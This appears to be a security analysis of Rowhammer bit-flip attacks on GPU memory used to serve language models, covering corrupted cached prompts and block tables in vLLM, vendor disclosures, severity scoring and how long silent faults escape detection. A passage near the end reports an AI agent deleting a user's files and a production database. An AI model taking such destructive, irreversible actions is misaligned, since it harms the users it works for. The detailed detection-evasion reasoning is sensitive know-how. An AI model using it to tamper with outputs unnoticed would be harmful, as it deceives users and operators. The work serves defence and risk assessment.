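The *GPUBreach* researchers found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default, and withheld the providers' names to protect their customers. In the later *GPUThor* study, the team rented an A4000, A4500 and A5000 from a provider that did not let customers turn ECC on. That provider may be one of the earlier two, so the studies describe two or three companies.

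This sample is small, and the researchers were looking for vulnerable cards rather than surveying the market, but the result still matters to those companies' customers. NVIDIA tells users to turn ECC on, but customers can do this only if they have access to the setting, and even then they may not know it is off. *GPUBreach* attributes this default to the loss of speed and usable memory when ECC is on.

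The GPUThor experiments also came closer to an attack on a real service than most laboratory work does. On three of the four card models, the researchers were paying customers who flipped bits in a commercial provider's hardware. The provider's cards had vulnerable memory and ran without error correction, and customers could run code on them. The researchers flipped bits only inside virtual machines that they controlled and did not affect other users.

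Attacks are also now fast enough to make renting a GPU for them cheap. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* states that the whole GPUBreach takeover of an A6000 takes less than 20 seconds. That figure can only refer to the final step, because Lin and colleagues needed most of a day for the whole attack with the older method. That method took almost seven hours in total on a rented A4000 and about four on an A4500, compared with about a minute for GPUThor.

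### Whether the conditions occur together

*From Token Changes to Task Failures* lists three conditions for flipping a bit in another customer's cached prompt. The GPU must have GDDR6 memory, untrusted tenants must share it without hardware partitioning, and the flip must go undetected. Yamamoto and Matsuura argue that all three hold for the RTX A6000 and A4000.

The evidence on memory and error correction is good, since researchers have flipped bits on both cards and some clouds rent them out with ECC off. The evidence on sharing is weaker. The paper notes that these cards don't offer hardware partitioning, so tenants who shared one would lack that protection, but that doesn't mean any provider lets strangers share one. A customer who rents a cloud machine with a GPU often gets the whole card.

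No published study identifies a commercial service that meets all three conditions. One may well exist, because each condition is fairly common and small providers have a financial reason to divide their cards. The number of exposed services is unknown and cannot be inferred from the number of vulnerable cards.

An attacker who takes over the host does not need to share a GPU with the victim. A platform's exposure to this attack depends mainly on whether it gives customers direct access to a GPU on a shared operating system, and whether its GPUs are among the vulnerable models.

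### How long cached text stays in place

A prefix block is a target only while it remains in memory. Reuse times give some idea of how long that is. Wang, Han and colleagues analysed Alibaba Cloud's request records in 2025 and found that the service last reused 99% of cached blocks within 97 seconds, but reused blocks from system prompts for up to 20 hours, as reported in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*.

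Most cached text belongs to individual conversations, which explains why it stays in the cache so briefly. An attacker targeting one person's text would have to act within a minute or two. A popular system prompt can stay cached for up to 20 hours, and it is also the text that the most users share. Less popular prompts presumably disappear sooner. Other providers may have more or less memory for the cache, or different rules for clearing it.

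On the most vulnerable cards, weak cells are no longer too scarce for such an attack. The six prefix blocks in Yamamoto and Matsuura's experiments take up 13.5 mebibytes. If weak cells are evenly spread, the number in the memory those blocks occupy is the flip rate per gigabyte multiplied by 0.0132.

| Flip rate on an A6000 with ECC off | Weak cells under six prefix blocks |
|---|---|
| first GPU attack, 2025 | 0.2 |
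| GDDRHammer, 2026 | 10 |
| GPUThor, 2026 | about 1,500 |

An attacker would usually have found no weak cells in the memory storing a given prompt's data by the 2025 figures, but would find more than enough by the 2026 figures, though only some of them hold the bit value that can flip. The attacker would still have to reach those cells, which nobody has yet done physically. The attacker's own data has to lie close to the block in the memory chip, and vLLM reserves its memory in large pieces, so most blocks probably have only other vLLM data around them. Even if an attacker did flip bits there, a card with ECC on would repair nearly all of them.

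### NVIDIA's two notices

NVIDIA published its first Rowhammer notice in July 2025, after the University of Toronto team attacked an A6000. The company emphasised that the card had ECC turned off and that the same researchers had found ECC effective. It added that the risk depends on the memory, platform, design and settings, as The Hacker News reported.

The researchers told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026. The company asked them to keep it secret until 25 August, when it planned to publish a new notice. For almost four months, NVIDIA's public advice still recommended a defence it knew was incomplete. Such delays are normal in security research and give a company time to prepare, but NVIDIA could prepare little in software because the weakness is in the hardware. OSG warned its members that a driver update alone would not fully remove the weakness.

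Besides the advice described earlier, the August notice recommends that operators review how they share GPUs and separate customers' programs, according to OSG. It lists demonstrated flips only on the four workstation cards. The attack has no CVE number, the identifier security teams normally use to track a vulnerability, so software that scans a company's systems for known CVEs would probably not report an exposed card.

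### How the cloud companies responded

The researchers also reported GPUBreach and GPUThor to Google, Microsoft and AWS. The only response from a cloud company that the paper describes is Google's $600 bounty for GPUBreach. Lin and colleagues told the provider of their rented cards that ECC was off, but they do not report whether the provider changed the setting.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether this silence reflects low risk or low priority. The largest clouds may have little to fix if they give each customer whole GPUs, use mostly HBM models and separate customers with a hypervisor. Smaller companies that rent out workstation cards are more exposed, and they are less likely to have a security team that researchers know how to reach.

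### Two reports to vLLM

The developers of vLLM received two reports of bit-flip weaknesses in 2026. Yamamoto and Matsuura reported the unprotected prefix blocks on 8 April and proposed a patch, which the maintainers declined because they thought the attack implausible in current deployments. On 15 September, Wang and colleagues reported that a wrong entry in the block table can connect one user's request to another user's text. The vLLM team confirmed this as a vulnerability a week later. The researchers also reported it to the developers of SGLang and Sonar, and Sonar's maintainer reproduced the problem independently on 10 November.

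The two decisions look inconsistent because both attacks need a fault in memory that the attacker is not allowed to write to. They are easier to reconcile if confirming a vulnerability means only that the software behaves wrongly once the fault occurs. The block-table attack has a more definite effect, since it can reveal private text as well as change an answer. Wang and colleagues had also carried it out with physical bit flips, while the April report relied on flips made in software. The remedies differ too, since comparing a few block numbers is much less work than computing a checksum over millions of bytes.

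An attack on a prefix block in GPU memory requires the attacker and victim to share a GPU. When an installation keeps its block table in main memory, an attacker who targets the table only has to share a host with the victim, which is more common and is routine in large clouds. This does not apply to vLLM's newer component, which keeps the table on the GPU.

The threat also changed between April and September. GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge were already public when the maintainers declined the first report in April, but after GPUThor appeared in August, operators could no longer assume that ECC would stop such attacks. We don't know whether this influenced the vLLM team, but it would be a good reason to reconsider the decision, at least for operators who share GDDR6 cards.

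### A severity score of 1.8 or 5.3

Yamamoto and Matsuura's April report rated their attack at 1.8 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale for security flaws. In November, they raised it to 5.3. The scale adds a number for how easily someone can carry out the attack to a number for how much harm it does, and then rounds up to one decimal place. The harm is

6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)],

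where C, I and A stand for damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether data is correct) and availability (whether the service works). Each is 0 for no damage, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high.

The researchers first rated the attack as requiring physical access to the machine, but now rate it as something a tenant can do with a program. They also now rate the damage to availability as high, because a flip in the top exponent bit can turn every answer that uses the prompt into gibberish.

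| Assumptions | Ease of attack | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| physical access, some wrong answers | 0.38 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| a tenant's program, some wrong answers | 1.05 | 1.41 | 2.5 |
| a tenant's program, some wrong answers or a useless service | 1.05 | 4.22 | 5.3 |

Most of the increase comes from the gibberish. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* defines the attacker's aim as causing wrong answers without revealing the fault, so it counts gibberish as a failure. The paper's main attack should therefore score 2.5, which is low on the scale. The medium score of 5.3 applies only if the same tenant doesn't try to hide the fault.

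Neither number measures how likely an attack is. The basic score doesn't reflect how many services share GDDR6 cards or leave ECC off, so a maintainer could accept the 5.3 and still consider the attack implausible in most installations. The score is also the researchers' own assessment, not that of vLLM's maintainers.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

No public report describes anyone using bit flips to change the answers of a deployed model service. When the first GPU attack became known in July 2025, TechSpot wrote that nobody was actively exploiting it. OSG's August 2026 advisory mentions only demonstrations by researchers.

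Such an attack might go unrecognised, so the lack of reports is less reassuring than it would be for ordinary break-ins. A false block-table entry disappears with the request that used it. On a card with ECC, repeated attempts would cause crashes and error records, but these look like failing memory. An operator might return the card to the manufacturer as defective without suspecting that a customer caused the errors.

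Attackers also have simpler methods. The container flaw of July 2025 did not require weak memory cells or a particular model of card, and it gave attackers similar access to other customers' programs. As long as flaws like that keep appearing, someone who wants to tamper with a hosted model has little reason to use Rowhammer, except against a provider that installs software updates promptly.

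## How many people an undetected flip could affect

A damaged copy of a shared model could give wrong answers to thousands of people a day, but a single flip is unlikely to affect all of a large service, because it changes one copy in working memory and large services run many. The number of people harmed also depends on how often the flip makes an answer wrong and how soon somebody notices the damage or happens to restart the copy.

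### What spreads the damage and what contains it

A flip in one replica can affect many people because the replica's users share its weights and cached prompts, popular prompts stay in the cache for hours, and most of the wrong answers look like ordinary mistakes.

The flip doesn't affect the other replicas or the stored model file. When the provider restarts the affected replica, perhaps for a software update, the replica loads clean weights and builds a new cache, which removes the damage even if nobody knew about it.

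There are exceptions. An attacker who has taken over the host might also be able to change the stored file, if the host has permission to write to it. Some services copy cached text between machines to avoid recomputing it, and this could carry a damaged block to other machines.

A replica can also be much larger than one GPU. vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes a deployment of the language model GLM-5.2 on 24 GPUs, in which four groups of GPUs process the prompts and a fifth generates the answers. If each prompt-processing group keeps its own cache and gets an equal share of the requests, a flip in one group's cached prompt would affect about a quarter of the requests. A flip in the weights of the group that generates the answers could affect every request.

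Even a single replica may hold more than one copy of the cached text. According to llm-d, which develops software for serving models on clusters, one common way of dividing GLM-5.2 among eight GPUs keeps eight copies of the KV cache. Each GPU uses its own copy for its part of the calculation, so a flip in one copy would leave the other seven parts intact. The flip might change the answers less than in the single-GPU experiments, but it could still affect every request that uses the prompt.

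### An illustrative service

Suppose a service divides ten million requests a day evenly among 200 replicas, so that a damaged replica handles 50,000. Suppose also that all 50,000 share the damaged system prompt and that the model would otherwise have answered them correctly. The table applies the rates that *From Token Changes to Task Failures* reports for flips of the top mantissa bit in a cached prompt. The ranges come from the study's 95% intervals.

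| Type of question | Answers changed per day | Correct answers made wrong per day | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple choice) | 32,000 | 1,900 | 1,450–2,450 |
| TriviaQA (short facts) | 265 | 155 | 85–240 |
| MBPP+ (short programs) | 6,500 | 145 | 0–400 |

For a different service, the expected number of spoiled answers is

(R / n) × s × c × h × D,

where R is the number of requests per day, n the number of replicas, s the share of requests that use the damaged prompt, c the share that the model would otherwise answer correctly, h the chance that the flip spoils a correct answer, and D the number of days. If only a quarter of the requests used the prompt and the model normally got 80% of them right, the 1,900 would fall to 380. With 20 replicas instead of 200, it would rise to 3,800. A small provider with one replica has no such protection, although it also has fewer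 users.

The chance h is an average, and the most harmful of the study's 30 flips would spoil 2,900 answers a day in this example. A flip that turned every answer into gibberish would do more damage, but users would complain within minutes.

Flips in the weights would apply to all 50,000 requests regardless of the system prompt, but might distort few of the answers. For example, a model biased towards one brand of cola would mislead only people who ask about soft drinks.

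At the 1.5% rate measured on MMLU-Pro, ordinary changes in batching would turn 150,000 correct answers a day into wrong ones across the whole service, about 80 times as many as the flip does. They would presumably also correct some wrong answers.

### From requests to people

The number of people affected depends on how the service assigns requests. Suppose one million people each send ten requests a day. If each request goes to a random replica, about 49,000 people get at least one answer from the damaged replica. At the MMLU-Pro rate, about 1,900 of them get a wrong answer because of the flip, and hardly anyone gets two.

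Many services instead keep sending a person's requests to the same replica, which can then reuse the cached conversation. Only 5,000 people then use the damaged replica, but all ten of each person's requests go there. If the errors are independent, about 1,600 of these people get at least one wrong answer, and some get several. They are more likely to notice that something is wrong, but other users have no reason to believe them.

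### Checking every batch

The checksum that Yamamoto and Matsuura added to vLLM would normally limit the damage to one batch of requests. With 32 requests in a batch, a flip would change about 20 answers and spoil 1.2 at the MMLU-Pro rate, no matter how long the prompt stayed in use. On the trivia questions, it would spoil 0.1. To still spoil 1,900 answers a day at the MMLU-Pro rate, the attacker would need nearly 1,600 successful flips, or one every 55 seconds.

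Checking every batch can add little overhead. The cloud company Cloudflare reports in *Smaller, faster, safer* that a separate validation step for each batch reduced throughput by less than 1% on a mid-sized production model and made the slowest responses less than 1% slower. Checksums over large cached prompts could add more overhead.

### One bad replica in 200

Without such a check, a provider that relies on average quality would probably miss the flip. Suppose the model normally scores 80% on a multiple-choice test. If the flip makes 3.8% of its correct answers wrong, the damaged replica scores about 77%, but the service-wide average falls by only 0.015 percentage points.

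A test would need a very large sample to detect such a small drop. For a score of 80%, the number of questions needed to make a drop d twice as large as the sampling error is

n = 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 / d².

For the service as a whole, d is 0.000152, so the provider would have to mark about 28 million answers. For the damaged replica alone, d is 0.0304, so about 700 answers are enough. Testing all 200 replicas separately would take 140,000 questions. Four or five healthy replicas would look equally bad by chance, but a second round of questions would clear most of them.

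Testing each replica separately can detect a flip only if the test questions use the damaged data. If the flip is in the cached prompt of one customer's chatbot, a standard test with a different prompt never reads the damaged block, so the replica gets its normal score.

### Anthropic's three bugs

Accidental faults are the best available evidence on how long a partial loss of quality can last in a real service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes in unusual detail three software bugs that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025.

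| Cause | When | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| The service sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts | from 5 August, with a fix on 4 September that took longer to reach some platforms | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, made unlikely tokens look likely | 25 August to 2 September | some answers from Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, with Thai or Chinese characters in English text or obvious errors in code |
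| New code exposed a compiler bug that could discard the most likely token | from late August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5, and to 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

Users discovered the problem, and some complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. On 29 August, a routine change in how the service divided its traffic had sent many more requests to the wrong servers. On 17 September, six weeks after the routing error began, Anthropic declared the incident over on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025).

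Anthropic did not identify the routing error during its first 24 days, when it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. One bad replica in 200 would handle 0.5% of requests. If the flip in the illustrative service also went unnoticed for 24 days and the damaged prompt stayed in use throughout, it would spoil about 46,000 answers at the MMLU-Pro rate.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. This share is much larger than 0.8% because people send many messages and the error grew in late August. Anthropic also kept follow-up messages on the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none, and the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

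Anthropic's usual tests missed the loss of quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on its production systems.

### Two investigations at OpenAI

OpenAI had a similar experience with Codex, its programming agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) explains that public complaints increased after a new model came out on 15 September 2025, although the main product statistics showed no immediate problem. The team then let users attach a report to a conversation, and engineers could trace each report to the exact hardware that had produced the answer.

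The team found no single large cause, but it found that some older hardware performed slightly worse and removed that hardware. It also found a bug in how the software restricted the model's choice of tokens, which made some answers switch language mid-sentence. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, while one replica in 200 would handle 0.5% of requests. Tibo does not say how long either fault had lasted.

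*Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes the second investigation, into strange crashes in Rockset, a database that ChatGPT uses to search conversations and connected files. Engineers examined individual crashes closely for days without finding the cause. They then analysed the records of every Rockset crash from the previous year and found that one group came from a single physical cloud host whose processor made arithmetic errors.

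Several virtual machines had run on that host at different times, which had hidden the pattern. The crashes stopped when OpenAI took the host out of service, but several weeks of stress tests failed to reproduce the fault. Rockset runs several copies of the affected service, so users noticed little. This evidence includes only errors that crashed the program, so it excludes any wrong search results the processor produced without a crash.

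### Silent errors in large fleets

Large companies have been finding defective processors for years. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) traced missing database rows to silent processor errors and said such problems can take months to resolve. Meta (2022) added that these errors leave no record in system logs and can spread through several services.

Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one silent fault per thousand devices and says that wrong inference results can reach thousands of users. If each of the 200 replicas in the illustrative service used eight GPUs, one or two of the 1,600 GPUs would be defective at that rate. The service would therefore probably have a bad replica even without an attack.

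One of Meta's tests covers its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. If that were the only test and it caught every fault, a fault that started at a random time would go undetected for three to four weeks on average. Meta also covers the fleet in days with short tests that run alongside normal work, and it looks for suspicious patterns in program errors.

Most other figures come from training. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that one silent error occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. Meta blamed such errors for six interruptions in 54 days of training. These figures leave out errors nobody noticed, and a training run uses thousands of chips on one task, so they do not give a rate for a single replica.

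ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, published two more detailed studies in July 2026. One of them, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), checked calculations during training and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs over 35 million GPU-hours. Only three caused a visible failure in training. At the same rate, the service with 1,600 GPUs would have an incident about every seven weeks.

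In one of these GPUs, a single bit changed in a number stored in HBM, and ECC did not report it. This was the closest natural equivalent to a bit-flip attack. Another GPU with a memory fault passed every offline test after a restart, but the fault returned a month later.

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the other ByteDance study, examined 23 defective GPUs. Standard stress tests had missed more than 60% of defective devices. About 40% of the faults appeared roughly a year after the GPU entered service, so testing new hardware is not enough. Some GPUs gave a wrong result every time they repeated the calculation that had exposed the fault, while others did so as rarely as once in 100 million repetitions. Engineers usually suspected the software first and could lose weeks looking for a nonexistent bug.

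### Where the comparison with an attack holds

These cases suggest that a fault in a small part of a service can last for weeks. In several of them, the usual tests missed the fault, and engineers found it only when they connected failures or complaints to particular servers. A provider could investigate a suspected attack in the same way, as long as it records which replica produced each answer.

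The cases are weaker evidence about how much harm a flip would do. Anthropic's bugs were in software and affected many servers at once. To reach 16% of requests in a service with 200 replicas, an attacker would have to damage 32 of them. The hardware faults also differ from a single flip. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) found, in a large simulation of faults in a GPU's circuits, that only a minority of the bit-flip errors changed just one bit. NVIDIA calls the effect of silent errors on large-scale training and inference "poorly understood" in *Silent errors in large scale LLM training*, @Scale's summary of a conference talk.

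Defective hardware also keeps making errors, which gives engineers repeated chances to find it. ByteDance's engineers, for example, run the same calculation on a suspect GPU and a healthy one until the results differ. Restarting the replica permanently removes a malicious flip in the weights, along with the evidence of it. An operator who suspects an attack should therefore compare the weights in memory with the stored file before restarting, even though a restart is the quickest way to protect users.

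An attacker can also choose when and where to cause damage. They might avoid the subjects that standard tests cover, or damage a new replica after each restart. An attack could therefore take longer to find than an accidental fault did. But a Rowhammer attack can cause crashes and memory errors that a defective arithmetic unit does not, and these might expose the attacker early.

All these reports also concern faults that somebody eventually found. They leave out faults that lasted longer or that users took for ordinary mistakes.

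### When a wrong answer does harm

A wrong answer does harm only if somebody or something acts on it. If one request in 100 were a medical question, the damaged replica would receive 500 of them a day. At the MMLU-Pro rate, the flip would spoil about 19 of the answers. Most might concern minor matters, and some patients would ask a doctor anyway, but one false reassurance about chest pain could be fatal. Nobody has measured h for medical questions, and the medical benchmark for *BlockJack* tested a different attack.

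Programmers who test code before using it would catch many of the 145 faulty programs a day in the example. Ordinary tests are less likely to detect a missing security check. Faulty code that passes these tests can stay in use for years after the damaged replica has restarted.

When decisions are automated, no one reads the model's replies, so a strange answer might go unnoticed. A program that sorts job applications or flags posts for removal may use only the label in each reply. It would reject a reply without a valid label, and nearly half of the spoiled MMLU-Pro answers lacked the required closing tag. The program would still accept about 1,000 wrong answers a day. Meta warns that silent errors in inference can also bypass privacy and integrity rules.

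Agents give an error more chances to matter because they work in many steps. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, all on the damaged replica, and each step fails independently. The chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − h)^20,

which is 54% at the MMLU-Pro rate and 6% at the trivia rate. Many agents would notice an error and correct it, so the share of failed tasks should be lower.

Some actions cannot be undone. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* relays reports from July 2026 that the model had deleted almost all the files on an investor's computer and an engineer's entire production database. OpenAI called such incidents rare. Nobody has suggested that bit flips caused them, but a flip that made an agent choose the wrong command could have the same result, and restarting the replica would not restore the data.

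### Would one method work at many providers?

Many providers use the same open models, GPUs and serving software. Yamamoto and Matsuura call vLLM the de facto standard for serving open models. An attacker who found a harmful bit in a public model file could look for the same bit at every provider that runs that file in the same number format. A weakness in vLLM's block table exists at every provider that runs the affected version.

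The physical part of an attack is much harder to reuse. The attacker has to get onto a machine at each provider and search its memory for weak cells again. To hit ten providers with identical software, the attacker would still need at least ten successful attacks, and each would usually damage one replica.

The second bug in Bronson's investigation had been in GNU libunwind, a widely used library that helps programs recover from errors, for more than 18 years. OpenAI's database ran into it repeatedly because the database handled an unusually large number of errors, interrupted its own work very often and had recently begun to use more memory during those interruptions. Other companies had the same faulty code but may never have had a crash from it.

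Separate installations can limit even a software fault. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms were unaffected by two of Anthropic's three bugs, although they used the same models. The third, a routing error, affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

Attacks that take over the host would be easier to repeat than attacks that must flip a particular bit in a model. GPUThor's takeover does not depend on which model the victim runs, so much the same program could work against providers that rent out the vulnerable workstation cards with ECC off. When providers use the same software, defenders also benefit, because one patch to vLLM can protect every provider that installs it.
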